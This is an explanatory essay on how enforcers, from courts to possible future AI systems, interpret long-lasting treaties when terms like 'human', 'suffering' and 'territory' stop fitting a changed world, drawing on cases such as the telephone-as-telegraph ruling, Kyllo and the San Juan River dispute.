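# How to Interpret Long-Lasting Agreements When Concepts Change

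## Why the words of a long agreement can stop fitting the world

Treaties, constitutions and charters bind people who had no part in writing them. The people who make such an agreement, its signatories, put what they want into words, and an enforcer later applies those words to cases. The enforcer may be a court, an institution or, one day, an AI system. Over a few decades this work is mostly routine, because the things the signatories were writing about still exist in roughly the same form. Over centuries, that may change. Scientists drop old theories, engineers build things that nobody had a name for, and a word that used to be easy to apply no longer settles some cases, or supports two conflicting answers. The question is what the enforcer should do when this happens.

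### An invented agreement

Suppose two powers divide all the resources they can reach, on Earth and beyond, along an agreed border. They promise that neither will cause "suffering" in its "territory" and that every "human" in either territory may leave. The agreement has no end date. The signatories know it will outlive them, so they appoint an enforcer, but none of them thinks the three quoted words need defining.

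Much later, three cases come up.

A woman in one territory has her brain scanned, and a computer there starts running a copy of her. The copy has her memories, her turns of phrase and her wish to emigrate, but the power that owns the computer refuses to let the copy leave. Is the copy a human?

The other power has built a mind unlike any animal's. It has no nerves and no face, but it gives up things it otherwise seeks in order to stay out of certain states. Are its owners causing suffering when they put it into those states every day for profit?

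The last case is a single computation split between machines on either side of the border, which exchange intermediate results many times a second. Suppose the enforcer has already found that something in this computation suffers. In whose territory does it suffer?

The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. On the day of signing, the extension of "human" had billions of members. An ontology is the set of entities and properties someone uses to describe the world. The signatories' ontology included people with one body each, pains that belonged to animals, and events that happened in one place. A term is determinate if, for every case, there is a fact about whether it applies.

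A fact can exist without anyone knowing it. There was a definite number of humans in the two territories at noon on signing day, though nobody knew what it was. If "suffering" is determinate, the enforcer who faces the strange mind has a research problem, perhaps a very hard one. If it isn't, research can't settle whether the word applies, and the enforcer will at some point have to decide.

### Three ways for a word to fail

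The mildest problem arises when someone invents something new. The Telegraph Act of 1869 gave Britain's Postmaster-General a monopoly on transmitting telegrams, and Parliament had defined a telegraph to include any apparatus for sending messages by electric signals. At the time, the only such apparatus worked by breaking and restoring a current, which produced clicks in Morse code. Then Bell and Edison sent the human voice down a wire by an entirely different process, and the court in *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London* (1880) had to decide whether the monopoly covered it. In his *Legal Testimony* of January 20th, 1880, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, swore that he had not contemplated the telephone even when he wrote an "exceedingly general" definition of "telegraph" for the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

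The judge, James Fitzjames Stephen, ruled that the telephone was a telegraph. He accepted that no legislator had telephones in mind, but held that they had used language wide enough to cover later discoveries about sending messages by electricity. An earlier Act, from 1863, had let telegraph companies open streets and hang wires over highways, and Stephen thought it absurd that those powers should depend on how the wire carried the message. In 1898, according to Hansard, a Treasury minister told Parliament that the exact words of the ruling were "very wide".

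Thomson and Stephen both knew what a telephone was and had the relevant facts about electricity. They reached opposite answers in that dispute because Thomson went by what the author of a definition had in mind, while Stephen went by what the Acts were for.

A worse problem arises when a concept splits in two. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, Omelianchuk and DeGrazia (2026) describe how this happened to "dead". For most of history, severe enough brain damage stopped the breathing and then the heart, and heart and lung failure destroyed the brain if it lasted long enough. A doctor who found no response, breath or pulse could assume that the brain, heart and lungs had all failed. In the 1950s, mechanical ventilators made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain was destroyed. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed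 irreversible coma as a new criterion for death, partly because surgeons wanted organs for transplant and could not lawfully take them from the living. People still disagree about when someone is dead. Jahi McMath was legally declared dead twice, in California in 2013 on neurologic grounds and in New Jersey in 2018 on circulatory-respiratory grounds, so a contract that fell due "on her death" would have had two due dates.

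The word "mother" has also stopped fitting some cases. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, discuss an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn: one woman may now produce the ovum, another carry the foetus and a third rear the child, and it is fruitless to ask which is the real mother. They argue that ordinary use of the word presupposed that one person normally did all three, which is no longer a safe assumption. They add that speakers can fix this fairly easily by ruling the new cases in or out, giving the word two senses, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother".

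An enforcer has less freedom than a community of speakers because the text already assigns a right or a duty using only the old word. When the signatories wrote "human", they had in mind a living body of a certain species and a person with memories and plans, and the two usually came together. The copied woman has the memories and plans without the body. The enforcer can invent new terms, but must still decide which of them the right to leave applies to.

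The third problem is that the words may rest on a false theory. The treaty of 1783 that ended the American War of Independence ran the northern boundary of the United States through the Great Lakes to the most northwestern point of the Lake of the Woods, and from there due west to the Mississippi. No such line exists, because the river rises well to the south of that point. Ahrens (2024), in *Defining the Northwestern Limits of the New Republic*, traces how the line got into the treaty. The negotiators worked from John Mitchell's map of 1755, on which a small inset chart of Hudson Bay covered the corner they needed. While they were sketching an earlier draft of the boundary, the American John Jay put the source of the river at a little under 49° north, and the British side's copy put it at about 47.6°. The lower figure followed the explorer Jonathan Carver, and Ahrens infers that Benjamin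 Franklin and the British commissioner Richard Oswald knew of Carver's finding and kept quiet to get the peace signed. The king's geographer, William Faden, stopped the line at the Lake of the Woods on his 1783 map and printed a note that nobody had information on the upper river. In 1818 the two governments settled on the 49th parallel instead, as far as the Rocky Mountains.

That repair took thirty-five years and required two governments that still existed and were willing to negotiate. It was also an easy case, since "lake", "river" and "west" all kept their meanings and only the geography was wrong. Sometimes the words themselves stop fitting the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an artificial agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers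 have specified through the movement of atoms. Its ontology then changes to a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's goal is stated in an ontology it no longer uses, and it cannot plan until it has some way to restate that goal. The computation on the border creates a similar but milder problem for "territory", because the signatories assumed that whatever happens to somebody happens on one side of a line.

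It isn't always clear which problem a case presents. The strange mind may be a new kind of sufferer, as the telephone was a new kind of telegraph. Or it may show that avoiding a state and feeling bad in it, which go together in animals, can occur separately. Or the eventual science of minds may include no single thing that corresponds to "suffering". An enforcer would have good reason to act differently in each situation, and may have to act before knowing which one it faces.

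### Neither vagueness nor regret

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that this is different from vagueness, and called it open texture. As Shapiro and Roberts define it, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies. People waver every day over vague words such as "heap" and "pink". "Gold" need not be vague in practice, but Waismann imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new sort of radiation. He also imagined that the cat next door grew to a gigantic size, or came back from the dead. Speakers haven't decided whether their words apply in such cases because they never saw the need to.

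People can remove vagueness, or at least reduce it, by drawing a sharper line, for example by agreeing that a man counts as tall from 1.835 metres up. With open texture, they do not know where to draw the line because they do not know where doubt will arise. If the two powers had defined "human" as anyone born of human parents, they would have excluded the copied woman without ever considering her, and still left open whether a child grown from a synthetic genome was human. Shapiro and Roberts do not decide whether open texture is a kind of vagueness, and they note that many philosophers would exempt words such as "gold" because, in their view, science can discover the boundary. Neither point helps signatories who have to choose their words before the discovery.

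A party's change of mind is a different problem. A power that comes to regret promising to let people go may still understand "human" perfectly well. Circumstances can also make a promise pointless while leaving its words intact. In wartime California, a business had taken a long lease on a neon sign before restrictions on night-time lighting came into force. Every word of the lease still applied, but the sign was no use to anyone.

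The problem also differs from value drift, in which enforcers' own aims shift over the years. An enforcer whose aims had never changed would still not know what to do about the copied woman. In practice, outsiders have trouble telling the two problems apart, because a power that regrets its promise has every reason to claim sincere doubt about what a word means.

### What signatories cannot foresee

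Signatories can't fully plan for all this. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2019), a report on agreements that people sign before advanced AI exists and want to keep afterwards, gives three reasons why.

Uncertainty is not knowing which of several known outcomes will occur, as with the toss of a coin. Indeterminacy is not knowing what the possible outcomes are. O'Keefe's example is an opaque bag that holds one die with an unknown number of sides. Nobody can tell without looking whether a seven is possible. Indeterminacy here describes a gap in the signatories' knowledge, not a term that fails to be determinate in the sense given above. Unfamiliarity is not knowing what an outcome would be like, and it can remain even when the outcome is certain. O'Keefe, who had never been to Uzbekistan, could be certain of a coming trip there and still not know what it would be like.

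If uncertainty is the only problem and the list of possible outcomes is short, the parties can write down who owes what under each. The two powers could have done this for the question of which of them would grow faster. For them, the question of whether anyone would ever copy a mind was more like the die in the bag. Even if they had known that copying was coming, they would still have been like the traveller to Uzbekistan, because they would have had to settle the rights of beings they had never dealt with and could barely picture.

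Agreements also have gaps because negotiation uses up time, money and goodwill, and because people tend to overlook bad outcomes even when these are fairly likely. The last reason O'Keefe gives matters more here, which is that parties often do not know how a court will read what they write. The legal scholar Richard Craswell, whom O'Keefe quotes, points out that a bare promise to deliver 100 widgets on July 1 has no gaps if courts invariably read it to mean delivery on July 1 whatever else happens. So whether an agreement is complete depends partly on how its reader interprets it. Two enforcers who apply different rules of interpretation to the same text are in effect enforcing two agreements, and signatories who say nothing about interpretation have left part of their agreement undecided.

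Recent work considers this question over much longer periods. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, it will be feasible to build institutions that competently pursue a stated goal, such as a compromise between rival powers, for millions of years. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, published by the research group Forethought in March 2026, considers early deals in which states such as the US and China would divide future resources. It finds that the expected gain from such a deal shrinks as the parties learn who is likely to win. If both papers are right, the parties may have reason to sign the most durable agreements ever made while they know least.

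### Seven views

There are seven main views of how to handle a word that no longer fits. Fixed-meaning interpretation keeps the sense the word had when the signatories used it. Purposive interpretation applies the word in the way that serves the agreement's aim, as Stephen did with the telegraph. Some philosophers of language hold that a word like "gold", and perhaps "human" or "suffering", named a real kind of thing all along, and that the enforcer should follow whatever science finds that kind to be. Researchers on artificial agents have tried to translate the goal itself by mapping the old model of the world onto the new one. Another approach is to ask what the signatories would have decided if they had known about the case and understood it, possibly by consulting stored copies of their minds. Another view, drawn from Jewish and Islamic law, is to hand the matter to a continuing authority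 that the community already accepts as entitled to rule on new cases. Others would act before anyone signs, by replacing doubtful concepts in the text with measurable quantities or decision procedures.

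## The view that terms keep the meaning they had at signing

Under fixed-meaning interpretation, an enforcer reads every word of an old agreement in the sense it had when the parties signed, however long ago that was. Solum (2015), in *The Fixation Thesis*, argues that legal texts are like letters in this respect. In Middle English, "deer" meant a beast of any kind, so someone who reads a twelfth-century letter about deer and pictures antlers has made a mistake of fact, even though every modern speaker uses the word that way. Similarly, the US Constitution promises the states protection against "domestic Violence", which then meant riots and uprisings, and a judge who took the phrase to cover wife-beating would have misread it.

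### The case for keeping the old sense

A treaty binds states because they agreed to it, and they can only have agreed to what they understood its words to mean. In a 1997 opinion at the International Court of Justice, Judge Mohammed Bedjaoui wrote that the law in force when a treaty is signed shapes what the parties intend, and that "future law, as yet unknown" cannot. Gilbert Guillaume, whom Nicaragua had appointed to the court for a single case, quoted the passage in his 2009 *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume*.

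The same complaint came up in May 2026, when the ICJ advised by ten votes to four that a 1948 labour convention protects the right to strike. The convention never mentions strikes, but it lets workers' organisations organise their "activities", and the majority held that striking is one of them. Judge Peter Tomka thought the majority had stretched the text beyond what states agreed to, and Judge Xue Hanqin called the result "human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation" (UN News, 2026). A summary by the law firm Fietta, *ICJ renders its Advisory Opinion on the Right to Strike* (2026), records that a number of states had consistently challenged the reading the majority adopted. Even Pradhan (2026), who supported the outcome in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, wanted reasoning more in keeping with state consent.

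No concept had changed here, since everyone in 1948 knew what a strike was. That helps the dissenters a little, because silence about something familiar looks more like a refusal than silence about something nobody had imagined. It also helps the majority, because striking was one of the best-known things that trade unions did.

Parties also need to know their duties in advance. Binder (2024), in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, describes how treaties tend to "freeze" the law when they are adopted, while the rule that parties must keep their agreements stabilizes what each can expect of the others. The two powers that promised to let every "human" leave can't plan around that promise if a change in how people use the word could make it cover a thousand times as many beings.

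Keeping the original meaning also limits the enforcer's power. The two powers appointed someone to apply their promises, not to write new ones. In 1950 the ICJ described its duty as "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them" (quoted in Binder). An enforcer who may update what words mean can revise the text without asking anyone, and can shrink duties as easily as extend them. If later speakers stopped calling some despised group "human", an enforcer who followed current usage would let the powers trap that group, while one who kept to the old sense would still forbid it.

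Small updates to how a treaty is read add up over centuries. The treaty scholar Mark Villiger, whom Binder also quotes, observed that parties may in practice "gradually wander from interpretation to the customary modification of the treaty". In its opinion on strikes, the ICJ (2026) described a "progressive recognition" of the right by the labour organisation's supervisory bodies, which suggests that the change came through a series of readings rather than at a single moment.

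Suppose, for illustration, that an enforcer updates the meaning of "human" every thirty years, and that the signatories would have accepted each update with a probability of 95 per cent. If the chances are independent, the probability that they would have accepted all thirty-three updates over a thousand years is about 18 per cent. An enforcer who returns to the original meaning each time may make mistakes just as often, but won't build one mistake on another. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of fixed meaning, because evidence of how people once used a word also gets lost.

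### Contemporaneity and the intertemporal rule

International lawyers call the treaty version of this view the principle of contemporaneity. Guillaume collected examples of its use. In 1952 the ICJ gave the word "dispute", in American treaties with Morocco of 1787 and 1836, the meaning it had when the parties concluded them. That meaning covered criminal as well as civil cases, so an older meaning is not necessarily narrower. In 2002 a tribunal drawing the border between Eritrea and Ethiopia applied the principle to place names.

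Guillaume admitted that courts have sometimes let a term's meaning evolve. He thought that these cases, like those that kept the original meaning, started from what the parties intended when they made the treaty. This is a large concession, since parties can intend a term's meaning to change. They seldom write down whether they do, so courts rely on presumptions. Guillaume doubted that the ICJ had chosen the right one when it let the meaning of "commerce" evolve in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009).

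Lawyers often cite the intertemporal rule alongside this view, although the rule concerns changes in law more than changes in what words mean. It comes from the Permanent Court of Arbitration's 1928 award on the Island of Palmas, which lies between the Philippines and what is now Indonesia. The United States claimed the island through Spain, which had ceded the Philippines to it in 1898. Spanish sailors had apparently seen the island in 1526. The Netherlands claimed to have exercised authority there since at least 1677.

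The arbitrator, Max Huber, began with a rule that both sides accepted, that one must judge a legal act by the law of its own time. The effect of Spain's discovery therefore depended on the law of the early sixteenth century. Huber added that this rule governs the creation of a right, while its continued existence must "follow the conditions required by the evolution of law". By the nineteenth century, international law required a state to occupy territory effectively to claim it. So even if merely sighting land had once made Spain sovereign, it was no longer enough in 1898, and Huber awarded the island to the Netherlands.

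The American lawyer Philip Jessup objected that this second limb would require every state to keep checking whether it needed to acquire its own territory again. Holders of the fixed-meaning view can rely on the first limb, but the second is awkward for them. Huber didn't change the meaning of any word, yet a right that might have been valid when it arose had lapsed because the law changed.

In American constitutional theory, the view rests on two claims, which Solum distinguishes. The fixation thesis is that the "communicative content" of a provision, what it conveys given the usage and context of its time, became fixed when people framed and ratified it. The constraint principle is that officials ought to follow that content. Originalists accept both, but someone could agree that "deer" used to mean any beast and still see no reason for a modern gamekeeper to follow that meaning. Fixation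 is a claim about how language works and is hard to deny. Most of the disagreement is about constraint, and the arguments for it are based on consent, notice and the limits of the enforcer's power.

### How an old meaning reaches new things

An agreement whose meaning is fixed at signing can still apply to things that didn't exist then. Solum distinguishes what a text conveyed from the cases to which people later apply it. What the text conveyed stays the same, while the facts keep changing. He finds it implausible that anyone settled in 1791 whether infrared surveillance is a search.

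That question came before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). In January 1992, two federal agents pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon from across the street. The garage roof and one wall were unusually warm, which suggested the lamps used to grow marijuana indoors. The agents got a warrant partly on that evidence and found more than a hundred plants. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable "searches", and the Court had to decide whether scanning the house without touching it counted as one.

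The court held, by five votes to four, that the police had searched the home. Justice Antonin Scalia, an originalist, cited an 1828 dictionary that defines search as to "look over or through for the purpose of finding something". The scan fits that definition, but so does an officer looking hard at a house from the pavement, which the court had long held was not a search. The old meaning therefore could not settle the case by itself. Scalia asked whether the device had revealed anything about the inside of the home that the police could otherwise have learned only by going in. He defended this test as a way to preserve the privacy that people had when the amendment was adopted. The dissenters replied that the imager had only picked up heat from the outside of the walls. Scalia answered that a powerful microphone likewise picks up only sound that has already left the house.

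*Kyllo* is a good example of a court applying an old word, "search", to a new device, the thermal imager, but the Court relied less on the word's meaning than one might expect. It decided the case by preserving the level of privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, which comes close to an argument from purpose. Scalia also limited the rule to devices "not in general public use", so the protection might shrink once anyone can buy an imager.

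Guillaume's reading of the 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua is a purer example. The treaty gave Costa Rica free navigation on the San Juan River for purposes of commerce, and the question was whether that covered carrying tourists. He found that boatmen in the 1850s were already carrying paying passengers, including emigrants crossing Nicaragua to get from the east coast of the United States to California, and he saw no reason to treat tourists differently. He agreed with the majority on this point and ruled against the government that had appointed him, but he did so without allowing the meaning of "commerce" to change.

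A term read in its original sense can cover some later developments but not others. Guillaume describes a 1989 arbitration over a sea border that France and Portugal had agreed in 1960 for what became Senegal and Guinea-Bissau. The tribunal interpreted the agreement under the law of 1960. It held that the border did not divide exclusive economic zones, which did not exist then. But it held that the border did divide the continental shelf, including parts that later law added, because lawyers in 1960 already knew that the shelf's outer limit might move.

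The distinction between meaning and application can also let an enforcer reach results far from those expected at signing. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, quoted at length in Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ’s Method of Treaty Interpretation*, argues that "cruel" means the same today as it did in 1789 and only its application has changed. People then might not have called a public hanging cruel, and Americans now would. Dorf on Law's *Foolish Fixations and Useless Originalism* (2025), a critique of originalism, concludes that a theory which allows this much makes fixed meaning irrelevant to actual litigation. The criticism seems right for a word like "cruel", since two judges can agree on the definition and still disagree about which punishments are cruel. It is much weaker for "domestic violence" or "deer", where the old sense excludes most of what a modern reader would think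 of.

### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued in the *Harvard Law Review* about a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Hart thought such a rule has a core of settled meaning, which includes ordinary cars, and a penumbra of doubtful cases, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. A judge can apply the word "vehicle" as it stands to cases in the core, but has to consider what the rule ought to be in the penumbra, where the word's meaning doesn't settle the answer.

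Fuller replied with the example of local patriots who want to put a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it isn't obvious that the rule forbids it. Fuller argued that readers consider a rule's purpose from the start, not only when the core meaning of its words fails to settle a case. An ordinary car looks like an easy case because the reader already has some idea of what the rule is for. If Fuller is right, an enforcer who claims to apply only the old meaning is also relying on the old purpose.

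Defenders of fixed meaning can account for some of this. Solum counts context as part of what a text conveys, and the context of signing is as fixed as the vocabulary. For the park rule, that context includes what people knew about the purpose of parks when the rule was new.

Defenders of this view have more trouble accounting for Waismann's open texture than for Hart's doubtful vehicles. Anyone could have listed Hart's examples when the council passed the rule, but nobody would have thought to list Waismann's, such as a being that looks, talks and behaves like a man but is only a span tall.

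Hart borrowed the term "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961) and added that lawmakers haven't settled what they want in cases they never thought of. A council that bans vehicles from a park without thinking of electric toy cars has not decided whether quiet matters more than the children's fun. An enforcer won't find that decision in the record, however good the record is.

### When the old sense gives no answer

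A word causes worse trouble when the theory behind it is false. Suppose the two powers had signed in 1900 and had promised a prize to whichever founded a colony around another star first. One founds its colony, and three years later, by clocks on Earth, the other founds one ten light years away from it. To the signatories, "first" meant earlier in a single time shared by the whole universe. According to special relativity, no such time exists. No signal could have travelled from one founding to the other, so some fast-moving observers would find that the two happened in the opposite order. Even if the enforcer knows exactly what "first" meant in 1900, that meaning may not determine a winner.

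Not every false belief is this damaging, because the constraint principle does not require officials to follow the drafters' factual errors, as the critic at Dorf on Law points out. But whoever enforces the agreement must then distinguish a mistaken belief about the things a word applies to from a mistake that is part of the word's sense, and the text rarely makes clear which it is.

Originalists reply by dividing the enforcer's work in two. In Solum's terms, interpretation discovers what the text conveyed, which is an empirical question with true or false answers. Construction gives the text legal effect, and only normative reasons, such as democratic legitimacy or justice, can justify it. Where a text is vague, open-textured, ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, interpretation cannot decide the case, which then falls into what Solum calls a construction zone. The enforcer of the colony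 prize would learn from interpretation that the text does not determine a winner, and would then have to use construction to decide whether to use Earth's clocks, split the prize or withhold it. The constraint principle still forbids any decision that contradicts what the text does settle.

Some originalists dislike giving enforcers this much discretion. Gary Lawson calls the Constitution a "no-construction zone", and he and Michael Paulsen would fill the gaps with default rules, such as having judges defer to elected officials when the text is unclear. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport would apply the rules of interpretation that people used when the Constitution was adopted, which they hope would leave few questions open.

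The reply preserves the fixation thesis but undercuts the arguments that made fixed meaning attractive. In the construction zone, where the original meaning does not settle the case, the parties neither consented to nor had notice of either outcome, and the enforcer exercises the discretion that the view was supposed to deny. A default rule limits that discretion, but someone has to choose the rule. The parties could do so by adding one sentence to the agreement when they sign.

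### The copied woman

In the case of the copied woman, a fixed-meaning enforcer would start with how people used "human" when the two powers signed. It would not matter that none of the signatories expected a computer to run a human. It also would not matter if everybody called copies human by the time of the case, because that would be later usage, like the modern sense of "deer".

The old usage probably counts against the copy. People applied the word to living members of a species and often contrasted humans with machines, though those machines were not copies of people. An enforcer could reasonably find that the settled meaning was biological and rule that the power that owns the computer may keep the copy. Those who think this monstrous can ask the two powers to amend the agreement, but the owner can refuse.

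An enforcer who finds the old usage inconclusive has to turn to construction and apply a default rule. Guillaume held that when a clause limits a state's sovereignty, a court in doubt should read it narrowly, as an earlier world court had done in 1923 for the Kiel Canal. Under that rule the copy stays, but it may leave under a rule that resolves doubts in favour of whoever is asking for freedom. The signatories wrote down neither rule, so the enforcer would have to pick one.

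## The view that terms follow the agreement's purpose

Purposive interpretation, which Stephen used for the telegraph, can help when a term's fixed meaning doesn't settle a question, because signatories who never thought about copied minds may still have had a reason for letting people leave.

Treaty lawyers often combine this view with evolutionary interpretation, which gives a term its meaning at the time it is applied, on the ground that the parties intended this. But an enforcer can serve a clause's purpose while giving every word its old meaning, or follow current usage without asking what the clause was for.

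### Articles 31 and 32

Both methods must be consistent with two articles of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The International Court of Justice treats these articles as customary law, so it applies them even to states outside the convention and to treaties that long predate it.

Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its terms, in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. The interpreter therefore considers purpose from the start, as Fuller thought they should in his example of an army truck on a pedestal, but only as a guide to what the words mean.

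Article 31(2) defines the context to include the treaty's whole text, with its preamble and annexes, and any related agreements or instruments that the parties made or accepted when they concluded the treaty. If the two powers had opened their agreement by declaring that nobody should have to live under a government they wish to leave, that declaration would be part of the context.

Under Article 31(3), the interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and relevant rules of international law that apply between them. Parties that still exist can therefore continue to shape the treaty's meaning. If both powers had let copies emigrate for a century, that practice would largely settle the question for the enforcer. Article 31(4) gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one.

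Article 32 then covers the preparatory work, such as drafts and negotiating records, and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. The interpreter may use these to confirm a reading, but may use them to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012), in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, attribute this lower rank mainly to a suspicion that preparatory records are often incomplete and misleading.

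In practice, interpreters follow the numbered sequence loosely. Bjorge (2014), in *The Means of Interpretation Admissible for the Establishment of the Intention*, describes a single set of rules that the interpreter in principle applies all at once. Neither article settles whether a term's ordinary meaning is its meaning at signing or its meaning now. The ICJ faced that question in 2009 in a dispute about river boats.

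### Tourists on the San Juan

After going to war with each other, Costa Rica and Nicaragua signed a Treaty of Limits in April 1858, with a Salvadoran minister mediating. The treaty drew part of their border along the Costa Rican bank of the San Juan River, which left the water to Nicaragua. In return, Costa Rica got a perpetual right of free navigation on that stretch "con objetos de comercio".

In the 1990s Nicaragua began charging passengers on Costa Rican boats and making the boats stop at army posts. Costa Rica sued in 2005. By then one of the main questions was whether its boats could carry tourists.

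In *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice interpreted the phrase in two parts. "Objetos" can mean things or aims. Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would limit the right to cargo, and Costa Rica as "for the purposes of commerce". The Court found that Nicaragua's translation made nonsense of the sentence, which continues "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", words that can describe commerce but hardly articles of trade. The Court also noted that a peace treaty of 1857, which neither country ratified, had used "artículos de comercio" for goods. In 1887, when both governments sent English translations to US President Grover Cleveland for an arbitration, both wrote "for the purposes of commerce". This part of the Court's reasoning is consistent with the view that a treaty's terms keep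 a fixed meaning.

The second half concerned "comercio", which Nicaragua argued covered only trade in goods in 1858. Nicaragua admitted that carrying passengers was already a very profitable business on the river, but said that nobody then called it commerce. Costa Rica pointed to nineteenth-century dictionaries that gave "dealings between peoples" as a second sense, which would cover almost any trip. The Court rejected Costa Rica's reading because it would have left the limiting phrase with virtually no effect. It also rejected Nicaragua's, holding that even if the word had changed its meaning since 1858, the present meaning governs.

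Like Guillaume, the Court accepted that parties can intend a term to evolve. It said it would presume this, as a general rule, when the parties used a generic term, whose meaning they must have known was likely to change, and made the treaty for a very long period or without an end date. The Court took this reasoning from its 1978 judgment on the Aegean Sea. "Comercio" refers to a whole class of activity and the right was perpetual, so Costa Rican boats may carry anyone who pays a real fare, including tourists. Nicaragua could not demand visas or tourist cards from these passengers. The right did not cover police boats.

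The Court may not have needed the presumption, since Guillaume reached the same result on tourists by looking at who paid for passage in the 1850s. The first condition is also weak. The Court cited no evidence that anyone in 1858 expected the meaning of "commerce" to change, and inferred that expectation from the fact that the word is generic. In an agreement meant to last for centuries, the second condition always holds and most of the important words are generic, so the meanings of "human" and "suffering" would both be presumed to evolve.

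The Court relied more on purpose in a less famous part of the judgment. People in the villages on the Costa Rican bank used the river to get to school and to the doctor because overland travel was so difficult. They paid no fare, so this was not commerce. The Court held that they could keep using the river this way, since the parties could not have meant to cut them off from it by putting the border on the bank. *Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2010), a case note in the American Journal of International Law, observes that the clear language of the navigation clause seems to exclude such a right.

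### Mandates, turtles and the birch

The Court had first taken this approach in 1971, when it advised that South Africa was occupying Namibia illegally. South Africa had governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate, and the League's Covenant of 1919 called the well-being and development of the peoples in mandated territories a "sacred trust of civilisation". The Court held that these concepts were evolutionary by definition and that the parties must have accepted them as such. It therefore interpreted the trust in light of the right to self-determination, which had developed since 1919.

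In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body relied on the Namibia opinion in *US–Shrimp*. The United States had banned imports of shrimp from countries that did not require nets to let sea turtles escape. Trade rules from 1947 allowed measures to conserve "exhaustible natural resources", but India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand argued that this meant only finite stocks such as minerals, because animals reproduce. The Appellate Body ruled that living species can run out too, and that it had to read the words in light of present environmental concerns. The preamble of the 1994 agreement that founded the organization also supported this reading. It mentions sustainable development, so the parties had recently endorsed something close to the new reading. The United States still lost, because it had applied the ban in a discriminatory way.

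The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Tyrer v. UK* (1978). A court on the Isle of Man had sentenced fifteen-year-old Anthony Tyrer to three strokes of the birch for assaulting a senior pupil. The European Convention of 1950 forbids "degrading" punishment. The island's attorney general argued that birching did not outrage public opinion there. The judges called the convention a "living instrument", looked to the standards European states shared by then, and ruled that the birching was degrading.

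All these words remained usable after the change. People in 1978 knew what "degrading" meant as well as people in 1950 did, and everyone in 1947 knew what a turtle was. The changes were in opinion, or in knowledge of what could become extinct. The cases are therefore fairly weak evidence about what to do when a concept splits or fails.

### Two descriptions of one intention

Guillaume and other defenders of fixed meaning suspect courts of replacing the parties' intentions with their own. Bjorge counters that because treaties rest on consent, the purpose of interpretation is to find the parties' common intention, and the ICJ has justified its evolutionary rulings in those terms. In the Namibia opinion, it began from the "primary necessity" of following the parties' intentions.

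On this view, the disagreement is over how abstractly to describe an intention. Bjorge borrows an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A congressman votes for an amendment that guarantees "equal protection" because he believes government must treat people as equals where their fundamental interests are at stake. He doesn't think education is a fundamental interest, so he sees no conflict with separate and unequal schools. He has both a concrete and an abstract intention, and a court that outlaws segregated schools defeats the first but serves the second. The legal scholar George Letsas makes the same point about the people who drafted the European Convention. They wanted to protect fundamental rights, and they also had beliefs about what those rights were. Bjorge holds that the abstract intention should take priority.

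This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only fixed meaning respects consent. A signatory who expects to be wrong about some details has a reason to commit to the principle. The argument is less convincing as a general rule. Bjorge assumes that abstract intentions matter more, and Letsas says only that the drafters may have felt that way. States that distrust each other often bargain hard over details because they don't trust the other side's reading of a principle. Bjorge also defines the parties' intention as whatever result the Vienna rules produce when used correctly, which he admits comes close to assuming what he has to explain. Under that definition, an interpreter who follows the rules always honours the parties' intention, so intention can't serve as a check on the rules.

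### An embryo without fertilisation

The British case *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003) comes closer to a concept that splits. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 required a licence to create an embryo outside the body, and defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Fertilisation was then the only known way to create an embryo. Scientists later developed cell nuclear replacement, in which they replace the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with the nucleus of another cell. The egg can then develop like an embryo without being fertilised.

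Bruno Quintavalle, of the anti-abortion ProLife Alliance, asked the courts to declare that the Act did not cover such embryos. The High Court agreed in November 2001, and Parliament quickly passed a separate ban on reproductive cloning. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld that decision.

The Lords took their test from Lord Wilberforce's dissent in a 1981 case, in which the House of Lords held by three votes to two that a nurse could lawfully carry out part of an abortion under a doctor's supervision. The UK Supreme Court's *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty’s Revenue* (2023) reproduces the passage. Under the test, a judge presumes that Parliament was legislating for the facts it knew about. New facts may still come within the Act if they belong to "the same genus of facts", or if the Act has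 a clear purpose that can only be fulfilled by extending it. Judges should be less willing to extend a restrictive Act, and much less willing when the new thing differs "in kind or dimension" from what Parliament had in view. They must never ask what Parliament would have done had it known the facts and then supply the answer themselves.

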